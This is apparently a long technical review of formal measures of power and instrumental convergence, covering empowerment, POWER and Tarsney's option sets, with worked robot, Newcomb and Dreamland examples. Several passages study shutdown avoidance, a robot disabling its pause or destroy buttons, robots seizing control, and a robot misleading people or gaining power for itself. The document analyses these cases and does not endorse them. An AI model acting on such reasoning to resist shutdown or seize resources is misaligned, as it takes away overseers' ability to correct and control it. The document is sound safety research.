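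- Heitzig and Potham's measure: log₂(0.75² + 0.75²) = log₂ 1.125, or 0.170 bits.
- Average best value, the quantity behind POWER: with independent uniform rewards, the better outcome is worth 2/3 on average and the worse one 1/3. She gets 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.583.

The same calculations for other degrees of control give:

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham, ζ = 2 (bits) | Average best value |
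|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome is certain whatever she does | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Even odds whatever she does | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Each action hits its target 70% of the time | 0.119 | −0.029 | 0.567 |
| Each action hits its target 75% of the time | 0.189 | 0.170 | 0.583 |
| Each action always hits its target | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |

The average best value rises linearly with accuracy, so 75% accuracy gives half the gain from perfect control. Empowerment rises slowly at first, so 75% accuracy gives less than a fifth of its gain from perfect control.

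The measures disagree more deeply on the first two rows, where the person has no influence. Empowerment and average best value treat these rows as equal, but Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks a fixed outcome one bit above a random one. It also ranks the fixed outcome above a real choice with 70% accuracy, because two goals, each attainable with probability p, score higher than one certain outcome only if p is more than about 0.707. (The full 2026 definition also counts the present state as an attained goal, which adds 1 to every sum and leaves the order the same.) This ranking makes some sense in an objective meant to encourage predictability, but it's odd for a measure of what someone can bring about.

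Heitzig and Potham prove that, when final outcomes are the goals and the person is fully rational, their measure is never lower than empowerment if the exponent is 1. In the example, their measure would then be log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. With an exponent of 2, they prove this only for a version of empowerment that also subtracts the uncertainty left after the action. That version equals 0.189 − 0.811 = −0.623 in the example. The guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary empowerment, since their measure in the table is 0.170 and empowerment is 0.189. Heitzig and Potham conjecture similar relationships for decisions with many steps.

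The 75% figure could also reflect the person's mistakes rather than unreliable actions. If both actions work perfectly but she picks the wrong one a quarter of the time, her empowerment is 1 bit and her average best value is 0.667, the same as if she never made a mistake. Heitzig and Potham's measure is still 0.170 bits, because it depends only on how often she gets what she wants. The second version of POWER also returns to 0.583 if it is calculated from the policies she would actually follow.

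### Other people's responses

What a person can attain also depends on what other people do. In Tarsney's trees, the modeler has to enter other people's reactions as chance events.

Suppose the delivery robot can phone the bridge keeper before taking route A and ask for the bridge to be down. If it doesn't call, the bridge is down with probability 0.8, and route B is still available.

| How the keeper responds to a call | Lottery after calling | Probabilities of "on time" the robot can choose |
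|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Lowers the bridge | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 to 1 |
| Raises the bridge out of spite | (0, 1, 0) | 0 to 0.8 |

The robot, the town and the available actions are the same in all three rows, but the option sets differ. The spiteful keeper also expands the robot's options, because a robot that can predict him can guarantee that the parcel is late. By Tarsney's relabeled inclusion, he gives the robot more power than the helpful keeper does. Swapping "on time" and "late" turns the helpful keeper's range of 0.5 to 1 into 0 to 0.5, which is only part of the spiteful keeper's range of 0 to 0.8.

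The table assumes that the keeper reacts only to the call. If he could tell what the robot wanted and always prevented it, calling would have no fixed lottery. The same difficulty is more serious with predictors and Newcomb's problem.

Heitzig and Potham measure attainment by how likely a person is to reach each goal given what everyone else is expected to do, averaged over the goals the others might have. The 2025 version also distinguishes the person's expectations from the robot's. Suppose she wants to meet a friend and goes to the café where she expects him, but the robot predicts he will be at another one. Her attainment of that goal is low, even though she could walk to the other café.

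Her expectations of the robot also matter. In the 2025 version, she plans as if the robot will take the worst action it hasn't committed itself to avoiding. This assumption gives the robot a reason to make binding commitments, since each one makes her more willing to rely on it. Heitzig and Potham state that they don't make the assumption for the sake of realism. This part of the model doesn't describe how people behave, so an attainment calculated from it may be lower or higher than what a real person would achieve.

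### When the model of behavior is wrong

A measure of what someone would attain depends on a model of what she would do, so any error in the model carries over to the measure. In the menu example, suppose the robot believes that β is 3 when it is really 2. It offers her 19 options and calculates that she has 2.40 bits of power. She actually picks the right option 29% of the time and has 0.69 bits, whereas a menu of 6 would have given her 1.09. The robot has made her worse off while calculating that it has helped her, and it could not detect the mistake from the measure itself.

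A robot's errors can also reduce people's control over it. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each enabled button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because she can then choose whether to press it. But she loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses it forever if it is destroyed. In a simulation, she has a baseline of 100 bits with its help and 90 without. The robot disables the destroy button unless the chance that she presses it is negligible. It leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. A robot that overestimates how often people press the pause button would therefore disable it.

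The paper warns that faults in training or in the choice of goals could produce convenient but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behavior, and it calls for independent attempts to break the approach. As a partial safeguard, the robot favors actions that score well but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, since some actions will only seem to empower people. This limits how much the robot exploits an error but doesn't correct it.

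Their 2026 paper proves that the axioms imply the form of the measure. It also proves results about a robot that pursues a long-term total of human power, with extra weight on the least powerful. For example, if two people each have 1 bit of power, then with one setting of that weight, no gain to one of them can make up for taking away the other's bit.

The behavioral results cover a few small cases with simplified people. In one, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and discounts by 0.99 per step. If the robot acts on her first order, she gets what she wants with a discounted probability of 0.891. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.964, but asking a second time lowers it to 0.958, so the robot asks once. Another result shows that a robot gains by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, but this assumes one perfectly rational person and a robot that always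 maximizes. The two-button result relies partly on approximations and the simulation.

Heitzig and Potham present other predictions as hypotheses, without formal analysis. They expect the robot to follow social norms, divide resources fairly evenly and be reluctant to give people the means to harm one another. They also expect less welcome behavior. The robot might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about one another's behavior when false beliefs would help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham leave it to a follow-up paper to provide methods for estimating the measure in large environments and to test experimentally whether a robot using it would behave as predicted.

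## The case that outcome distributions leave out what matters

Turner and colleagues, Tarsney, and Heitzig and Potham define power differently, but all of them describe a position by the probabilities of what could follow from it. Some agents care about things that these probabilities leave out, such as the order of events, the fairness of a procedure or the honesty of their own conduct. The modeler can often include these things by distinguishing more outcomes, though doing so has a drawback. In some environments, the probabilities also depend on how the agent decides, and distinguishing more outcomes doesn't help with that at all.

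### Order and pattern

Suppose a fair coin places an agent in one of two states, town A or town B, and every day the agent either stays or switches to the other town. An agent that always stays spends its whole life in one town, while an agent that always switches never spends two days in a row in the same town. Yet under both policies the agent has an even chance of being in A on any given day, so their state-visitation distributions are identical at every discount rate. At γ = 0.9, each policy makes 5 expected discounted visits to each town.

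A reward function on states must give constancy and alternation the same value, and it can't make either one the only optimal policy. Moving to A for good gives 9.5 visits to A and 0.5 to B, and moving to B for good gives the reverse. The midpoint is (5, 5), the same as for constancy and alternation, so both are dominated options in the sense of Turner and colleagues. If a modeler deleted dominated options, an agent that wants to stay wherever the coin puts it would lose the one policy it wants.

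Waiting for the coin to land doesn't help, because staying is strictly better than moving only if the agent's starting state has the higher reward, and the agent could start in either A or B.

Counting actions as well as states distinguishes the two lives, since a reward of 1 for every decision to stay totals 10 for the first agent and 0 for the second. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a general way to single out a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, by giving a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise.

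That recipe works for one policy at a time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks that accept several policies and reject the rest. They prove that rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state can't express some of these tasks. One example is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where going up everywhere is acceptable and so is going left everywhere. If both policies are optimal, then up and left are both optimal moves in every square, so an agent that switches between them also acts optimally, even though the task rejects switching.

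We can check a small version of this in the two towns. Suppose it is acceptable to stay every day or to switch every day, but not to do one in A and the other in B. At γ = 0.9, the discounted counts are:

| Policy | Stays in A | Switches from A | Stays in B | Switches from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Move to A for good | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
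| Move to B for good | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

Mixing the top two rows in the proportions 95 to 5 gives (4.75, 0.25, 4.75, 0.25), and mixing the bottom two equally gives the same counts. Any reward function must give the two mixtures the same value, so none can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. For the same reason, no reward function can express the opposite task, in which only the bottom two rows are acceptable.

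Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the visitation distributions of the acceptable policies and of policies that differ from them by one action, then searches for a reward function that ranks the acceptable ones above the others. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several reward functions used together can characterize every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

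The more thorough repair is to treat the agent's whole history as the outcome. Always staying then gives an even lottery between AAAA… and BBBB…, and always switching gives one between ABAB… and BABA…, so the two lotteries share no outcomes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that a reward can then always express the agent's preferences if they meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The reward for each new event is the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. This generally requires a complete memory of the past.

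Bowling and colleagues also prove that a reward that depends only on the latest event is enough if and only if a further condition holds. Adding the same event to the front of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that event. The agent that loves a settled life breaks this condition. It likes two days in A exactly as much as two days in B, so the difference is zero. Adding a day in A to the front of each gives AAA and ABB. The condition requires these to be equally good, but the agent prefers AAA because ABB contains a move.

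Even a complete history omits what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. A robot that crosses a bridge and stays at the customer's door has the same history whether the bridge is still open or has collapsed, but it has followed the instruction only if the bridge is open. In any one known environment, a reward function can penalize every state from which the agent can't return. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function can express an instruction like this across all environments, unless the instruction doesn't really depend on what is possible. For an agent that follows such an instruction, how good one distribution is depends on which others it could have chosen, but the best-value formula scores each distribution separately.

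### Attitudes to chance

A parent has one sweet and two children, Ann and Ben. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than hand it to one of them. The lotteries, written as the probabilities that Ann and Ben get the sweet, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and she strictly prefers the third to the other two. Like the earlier agent that wanted to keep the customer guessing, she isn't maximizing expected utility over these two outcomes.

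Her option set contains the lottery she wants, but the set's convex hull is no longer enough to describe her options. A parent without a coin has the same hull but is worse off, because she can't choose that lottery.

The example raises a harder problem after the toss. Suppose the coin favors Ann. The parent can now give the sweet to Ann, give it to Ben or toss again, the same options she had before. If her option set determined her choice, she would keep tossing forever. A sensible parent gives Ann the sweet, because Ben has had his chance. Her choice depends on a past risk, whereas Tarsney's agents rank positions without regard to how they reached them.

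Ordinary caution about money is a milder case. Suppose an agent values a total reward of x at √x. Offered a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, it takes the 5, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. If it has already collected 100, it takes the gamble, which is now worth about 10.268, while the certain 5 is worth about 10.247. This agent maximizes expected utility over final totals, so lotteries describe it well. State-visitation distributions don't, because a reward that depends only on the present state can't adjust to how much the agent has collected. Skalse and Abate prove that, at discount rates of at least 0.5, two reward functions that rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order by total reward can differ only in the zero and unit of those totals, so no reward function can replace each total with its square root. They note an exception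 for environments shaped like a tree, where the end of each branch identifies the whole path that led to it.

The parent violates a deeper condition called separability, which requires that what happens in one state of the world contribute to an option's value independently of what happens in the others. She wants heads to give the sweet to whichever child, Ann or Ben, would not get it on tails. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition is the version of separability for lotteries with given probabilities.

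Groups can violate it too. The online essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern) uses an economy as an example. Traders who care a great deal about some event, such as a flood, spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence if it never happens. What the economy does in dry years may therefore depend on whether a flood was possible.

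The usual defense of separability is that agents who violate it do badly by their own lights when they face a sequence of choices. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, examines this defense using a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. It involves two choices, each settled by drawing one of a hundred tickets:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
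|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But within each choice, tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever option you take, and the other eleven tickets offer the same payoffs in both choices. Anyone who maximizes the expected utility of money must therefore take the safe option both times or the risky option both times.

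Thoma imagines an agent, Frieda, who has the popular preferences and faces the second choice in stages. Frieda first learns whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it isn't, she chooses between a certain $1 million and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. At the start she prefers to take the risk, but she knows she will want the certain million when the time comes. She therefore pays a small fee to bind herself to the risk. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends up poorer by the fee than if she had taken the same risk without paying.

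Thoma argues that whether Frieda is irrational depends on which of her attitudes define her ends. If her attitudes to gambles are among them, she does what best serves her ends at each moment, so the critic has no grounds for complaint. If only her attitudes to outcomes count, paying the fee is a mistake. But then nothing obliges her to act on her later preference for the certain million, so she can keep her money and carry out the risky plan anyway. She doesn't have to adopt separable preferences on either view.

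Thoma doesn't endorse either view, and both have consequences that a modeler may not like. If attitudes to gambles count as ends, almost any behavior can be rational. In one of Thoma's examples, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. He could add extra candy, at no cost, if the friend on his left wins, but he declines because the chances would be less equal. He has rejected a plan that is better if that friend wins and no worse if the other friend wins. If only attitudes to outcomes count, knowing an agent's utilities may not reveal what it will choose. The Cookie Monster, who cares only about cookies, could reasonably take either 40 cookies for certain or a coin toss for 100.

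Her argument concerns what rationality permits, so it doesn't show that any particular agent will resemble Frieda. It does undercut the argument that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility because training will eliminate systems that accept sure losses. Tarsney is himself skeptical of that argument, although his theorems assume expected utility maximization.

Including the toss in the description of each outcome works well for the parent's case. "Ann gets the sweet after a fair toss" can have a utility of 1 and "Ann gets the sweet without a toss" a utility of 0.8, with the same figures for Ben. Tossing is then worth 1, and giving the sweet away at once is worth 0.8. The parent also has no reason to keep tossing, because the first toss has already made the better outcomes available.

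Allais's puzzle is harder to handle this way. A modeler can add regret to the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing when there was no such offer. Thoma replies that an agent could care only about the money and still have the popular preferences. To represent that agent, the modeler would have to include in each outcome the whole gamble that produced it, which vastly increases the number of outcomes.

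### Refusing to act in certain ways

Suppose the delivery robot can get the drawbridge lowered by telling the keeper, falsely, that it is carrying medicine. Lying gives the lottery (1, 0, 0) over "on time", "late" and "lost", and taking route A without calling gives (0.8, 0.2, 0). A robot that refuses to lie takes route A, even though it prefers the parcel to arrive on time. If the keeper would lower the bridge in response to an honest request, the same robot would call him and accept (1, 0, 0). The robot chooses (1, 0, 0) over (0.8, 0.2, 0) when it can get it by an honest request but not when it would have to lie, so no ranking of these lotteries describes its choices.

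The obvious fix is to split each outcome in two, according to whether the robot lied. A large penalty for lying then produces the right choice, but the robot will still risk a lie if the chance of lying is small enough. Suppose "on time" is worth 1, "late" is worth 0, and a lie subtracts 1,000. The robot will accept a plan that raises the chance of being on time by 0.2 if the chance that the plan requires a lie is below 0.0002. A robot that refuses to lie whatever the consequences rejects the plan however small that chance is, which violates the continuity condition.

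Skalse and Abate study agents of this type, which rank policies by one reward and use a second only to break ties. They prove that no single reward function ranks all policies the same way, except in degenerate cases such as when the two rewards always agree or always conflict. In a finite environment, a single reward with a large enough penalty still ranks the right policy first, but it may misrank the others. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

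A robot might also refuse to tell one lie today even to avoid telling two tomorrow. If the outcomes record only the number of lies, a penalty for lying makes lying today the better option. The modeler can represent the refusal by ranking each day's lies as worse than all later lies combined, but the outcomes must then record when each lie happened.

Tarsney briefly considers agents with preferences about their own acts. He concedes that such preferences would rule out absolute convergence, because nobody could be certain that an agent would take a particular action if the agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to that action. He thinks the weaker forms of convergence could survive, because he finds it natural to suppose that, to an observer who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. He leaves a full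 treatment for another paper.

The earlier example of the two depots illustrates the reply. In that example, 72.5% of random agents chose the depot with the extra route. Suppose an agent can use that depot only by seizing it from its owner. If a fifth of agents refuse to seize anything, another fifth are drawn to seizing things, and the rest don't mind either way, the share that take the depot is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.725 = 0.635. As long as aversion and attraction are equally common, they move this share towards one half but never below it.

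Deliberate training upsets the balance between agents that refuse to seize control and agents drawn to it. Suppose developers train agents not to seize control, and 60% come to refuse while 5% are drawn to it. If 72.5% of the remaining 35% would seize control, the total share that would do so falls to 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.725, or about 30%. If no agents are drawn to it, a refusal rate of just over 31% is enough that most agents would not seize control. Tarsney's reply is therefore sound for an observer with no information, but it doesn't cover an observer who knows that a developer has trained against power-seeking.

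Its value depends on whether the training works. Tarsney sets out an argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, one premise of which is that developers can't be very confident, before deploying an agent, that they have trained a default tendency out of it. He regards this as an open question and mentions Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that agents built on language models are easier to align than those trained by reinforcement learning.

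An agent might keep such an aversion as it became more capable. In the comments on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the view that concern for the distant future would eventually crowd out concern for acting well. He argues that a smart agent usually changes itself because it planned to, and that an agent that cares about honesty would rate a plan to stop caring about it poorly. He accepts, however, that agents concerned only with the distant future will have more influence over it than agents with scruples, other things being equal. Agents with the aversion might therefore lose influence to others even if each of them kept it.

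Recording conduct in the outcomes also changes what follows from the theorems about power. After seizing the depot, the robot can no longer achieve an outcome in which the parcel arrives on time and the robot never seized anything. Neither position's option set then contains the other's, so we can't rank them by inclusion. Relabeled inclusion still applies, because swapping "seized" with "did not seize" in every outcome turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. But that swap treats attraction and aversion to seizing as equally likely, as Tarsney's reply does, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about an agent whose developers have trained it to have only one of them.

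### Worlds that respond to how the agent decides

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty.

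Writing down the option set requires the probability of each sum under each choice. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent makes the choice, so taking only the closed box counts as strong evidence that it is full. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. The choice can't alter the contents, so the closed box has the same probability q of being full whatever the agent does.

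| Theory and choice | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, closed box only | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | $990,000 |
| Evidential, both boxes | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Causal, closed box only | 1 − q | 0 | q | 0 | $1,000,000 × q |
| Causal, both boxes | 0 | 1 − q | 0 | q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |

An agent that maximizes expected money takes one box under evidential decision theory and both under causal decision theory. The two theories give the agent different option sets for every value of q, because matching the first row requires q to be 0.99 and matching the second requires it to be 0.01. The boxes, the money and the predictor's record are the same in all four rows, so the physical facts don't determine what the agent can achieve.

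The choice of states has the same effect. If the states are "full" and "empty", and their probabilities don't depend on the act, we get the causal set. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with fixed probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, we get the evidential set.

The causal set also depends on what the agent expects to do. If it expects to take both boxes, it should think q is about 0.01. If it expects to take one, it should think q is about 0.99, and its option set seems to include a 99% chance of $1,001,000, even though only 1% of those who take both boxes win that sum.

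Supporters of taking one box point out that agents who do so average $990,000, while those who take both average $11,000. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than the closed box alone would have given them. On their view, those averages reflect a correlation, and only the causal set consists of outcome distributions the agent can bring about.

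A modeler can avoid the dispute by starting the decision tree earlier, with the agent choosing its disposition before the predictor examines the agent. Choosing a disposition to take one box then causes the predictor to fill the box, so both theories assign that choice the lottery (0.01, 0, 0.99, 0). But this doesn't settle which options an agent has when it is already standing in front of the boxes.

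A footnote in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* traces such disagreements to different simplifications of physics. Causal decision theory follows from assuming that an agent's thoughts affect the world only through its actions. Updateless decision theory evaluates whole ways of deciding from the outset. It allows the agent's algorithm to affect the world directly, for example when a predictor scans the agent's brain. In Newcomb's problem, it gives the same pair of lotteries as evidential decision theory.

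An updateless agent's choice can't always be predicted from the option set at its current position, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose an agent can see inside two boxes. The small one holds $1,000, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An updateless agent that sees the million leaves the $1,000, although its option set at that moment includes getting $1,001,000 for certain. It does this because agents with that policy usually find the large box full.

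The ability to randomize freely also doesn't guarantee a convex option set. Suppose the predictor also leaves the closed box empty when it expects the agent to toss a coin, and is right about this 99% of the time too. By the evidential method, tossing a coin between the two choices gives (0.495, 0.495, 0.005, 0.005). The midpoint of the two choices' evidential lotteries is (0.005, 0.495, 0.495, 0.005), which gives the agent almost an even chance of the million. A Markov decision process rules out such a predictor because the next state can't depend on the policy that selected the action.

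Ordinary people can be predictors. The essay observes that people can gain friends and resources by adopting the ethics those friends want them to have. A bridge keeper might read the robots' code and lower the bridge only for those that would never lie to him. Two robots with identical motors on identical streets would then have different option sets if only one of them would ever lie to him, even if neither ever has occasion to lie.

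Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't solve this problem, because a reader can already tell from the four sums which boxes the agent took and whether the closed box was full, and therefore what the predictor expected. The two theories can agree on the outcomes and their utilities but disagree about how probable each outcome is. Another commenter on the essay recommends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which treats acts, states and outcomes as the same kind of thing and drops Savage's assumption that acts don't influence states. Both theories fit within that framework, so the modeler still has to choose one before writing down an option set.

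## How finely outcomes should be told apart

Splitting outcomes more finely lets a modeler represent agents that care about order, fairness or honesty. It also changes how many outcomes the agent can reach after each choice, and the results about relabeled option sets depend on those numbers. For example, the same robot in the same world can avoid shutdown under two thirds of relabelings in one model, four fifths in another and half in a third.

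### Relabeling preferences

The orbit vote of Turner and colleagues counts how many relabelings of a reward function favor each side. Turner later showed that we can count relabelings of preference orderings in the same way, meaning lottery rankings that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. We relabel an ordering by swapping the probabilities in each lottery and ranking the resulting lotteries by the original ordering.

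The robot with utilities of 1 for "on time", 0.75 for "late" and 0 for "lost" prefers route A, with the lottery (0.8, 0.2, 0), to route B, with (0.5, 0.5, 0). Swapping "on time" and "lost" turns these lotteries into (0, 0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), which the robot values at 0.15 and 0.375. The relabeled ordering therefore puts B above A. Keeping the original lotteries and swapping the utilities to (0, 0.75, 1) gives the same two values. Relabeling an ordering always has the same effect as relabeling its utility function, so if four of the six relabelings of a utility function favor avoiding shutdown, four of the six relabelings of the ordering do too.

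Turner concludes that, where the power-seeking theorems apply, learning that an agent's preferences meet the conditions should make us expect it, to some degree, to stay alive and keep its options open. But this expectation depends on the environment and on giving every relabeling equal weight, because the conditions allow almost any ranking of outcomes. A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* points out that the conditions don't require an agent to prefer controlling more matter and energy to controlling less.

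### One robot at three grains

Suppose a robot presses one of two keys, X or Y, at each of three steps, and always observes the same gray wall. An action-observation history is the full record of what an agent did and saw. Because the observation never varies, there are eight possible histories, four beginning with X and four with Y. Now suppose that pressing X at the first step shuts the robot down for good, and that key presses after that do nothing. There are still four histories beginning with each key.

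If each history counts as a separate outcome, as many utility functions favor shutting down as favor staying on. We can match each history that starts with shutting down to the one that starts with staying on and then continues in the same way. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns any utility function that favors shutting down into one that favors staying on, and vice versa.

Turner shows that this happens in every deterministic environment that offers the same number of actions at each step. With n actions and T steps, exactly n^(T−1) histories follow each first action, whatever that action does to the agent. The best behavior for a randomly chosen utility function then has no pattern and would look like aimless twitching. Turner also expects no interesting convergence in environments with chance events, but he has not proved this.

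The answer changes with how finely outcomes are told apart. Suppose the robot has a screen instead of the wall. While the robot is on, the screen shows the last key it pressed, and once the robot is off, the screen stays blank.

| What counts as an outcome | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after staying on | Relabelings that favor staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
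| All three screens, in order | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| All three screens and all three key presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The last column assumes that no two outcomes have the same utility. Distinguishing outcomes more finely first strengthens the tendency to stay on and then removes it. With fifty steps instead of three, the fractions in the first and last rows stay the same, but in the middle row staying on can lead to more than 500 trillion outcomes, while shutdown still leads to one.

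The tendency disappears in the last row because the outcomes now include the keys pressed after shutdown. Those presses do nothing, but they split the single outcome of shutdown into four, as many as the agent can reach by staying on. Relabeling the outcomes therefore makes the two option sets match.

Continuing to record a robot's key presses when it has no power is questionable. If the record stopped at shutdown, only one history would begin with X, and four fifths of relabelings would again favor staying on.

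Relabeling whole histories also turns ordinary goals into very odd ones. Suppose the robot assigns 1 to ending with Y on the screen and 0 to everything else. Two of the eight histories, YXY and YYY, satisfy this goal. There are 28 ways to choose two histories out of eight, so relabeling gives the goal 28 versions. Six favor staying on, six favor shutdown and sixteen are indifferent. But only two of the 28 are goals about the final screen. Most of the others reward an arbitrary pair of key sequences, such as XXY and YXX. If we relabel only the final screens, there are three versions, of which two favor staying on and one favors shutdown. The tie at the finest grain therefore applies to an agent whose goals are as likely to concern arbitrary key sequences as anything else.

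### Every behavior maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the POWER paper, gives a more direct argument about histories. It resembles the earlier recipe for singling out one policy, but it works for any rule for choosing actions, even one that only makes a robot twitch. Let the utility of a history be the number of steps at which the agent followed the rule. An agent that always follows the rule gets the highest possible utility, so it maximizes expected utility. If the rule for the three-step robot is to press Y, then X, then Y, the history YXY has utility 3 and every other history has less.

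(The recipe needs a small repair if breaking the rule can make an episode last longer. An agent with a rule to stop immediately could otherwise score more by carrying on and obeying the rule at every later step. Giving a score of 0 to every step after the first violation solves this.)

*comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, summarizes Shah's argument that maximizing a utility function doesn't imply pursuing a goal, because any behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behavior is directed at a goal. The reply accepts this reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals.

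The standard argument that incoherent agents lose money doesn't seem to supply that connection. In that argument, an agent pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple, and ends up with the apple it started with but less money. AI Impacts, a research group, defends the twitching robot with the example of an airline that claims to have drained a customer's money in this way by selling her a flight out and back. She ends up where she started, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip. An agent that cares about whole histories may always have wanted the sequence of swaps, so nobody can show from its behavior alone that it has made a mistake.

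Shah's argument shows that every behavior fits at least one utility function. Turner's result goes further and implies that when the outcomes are whole action-observation histories, relabelings don't favor one first action over another. The researcher Abram Demski said the debate over goal-directed AI had stalled partly because nobody had clearly defined "goal-directed". He thought Turner had supplied a plausible formal substitute, in which most coherent preferences of one kind lead to the behavior we expect of agents with goals, while most of another kind lead to essentially random behavior.

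The substitute works better for classes of preferences than for individual agents. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible also has a utility function over action-observation histories, one that ignores everything in the history except the paperclips. This agent would not twitch, even though a typical agent with a utility function over such histories would.

Neither Shah nor Turner predicts that capable AI systems will behave randomly. Shah thinks people are likely to build systems that pursue goals, which he presents as a belief about what people will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of the coherence arguments, objects that training usually grades systems on later results, which eliminates strategies that go around in circles. If he is right, facts about training, rather than von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, provide a good reason to leave most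 utility functions over histories out of the count.

### Dreamland

Distinguishing outcomes more finely can also make shutdown the favored option. Thorstad starts from the eight-state environment in which an agent can go left, go right or shut down, and replaces the shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but once inside it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

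If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Three states are enough if the agent can also rest in each of them, since one can stand in for the hall and two for the room. The proposition about keeping options open then implies that, for most distributions over reward functions and at every discount rate, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going left or right.

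A simpler version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a very patient agent can settle in any of k Dreamland states or in either of two ordinary ones, and the rewards of all k + 2 states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that the best state is in Dreamland is k/(k + 2). This is about 33% at k = 1, which is ordinary shutdown, and rises to 50% at k = 2, about 83% at k = 10 and about 98% at k = 100.

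Thorstad describes two ways defenders of the theorems could respond, and he thinks both have drawbacks. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. But then designers could easily remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland and letting them count sheep. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the Dreamland states as nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but he argues that it gives up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive. If an agent would treat a huge network of states much as it treats a single state, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state in a model.

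Few people would rely on the first response, because the figure of five sixths assumes that how much an agent likes one way of counting sheep is independent of how much it likes the other nine. Modeling sheep counting as ten outcomes instead of one doesn't make a delivery robot more likely to prefer it.

The second response preserves more of the original argument than Thorstad suggests. If every agent values all of Dreamland alike, we can merge its k states into one, and the best place to settle is then outside Dreamland with probability two thirds, however large k is. The tendency to settle outside disappears only if we also merge the two ordinary states. Defenders can therefore keep their conclusion if they have grounds, other than the number of states, for thinking that agents care more about differences outside Dreamland than inside it.

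The Dreamland problem arises only for comparisons that use relabeling. Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers. Merging two outcomes adds their probabilities in every lottery at both positions, so the first position still offers everything the second does. Merging can erase the first position's advantage but can't reverse it. If the comparison allows relabeling, merging can reverse the ranking. When Dreamland has ten states, it contains a copy of the two ordinary ones, but if we merge the ten into one, the ordinary pair contains a copy of Dreamland.

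### Counting the options on a menu

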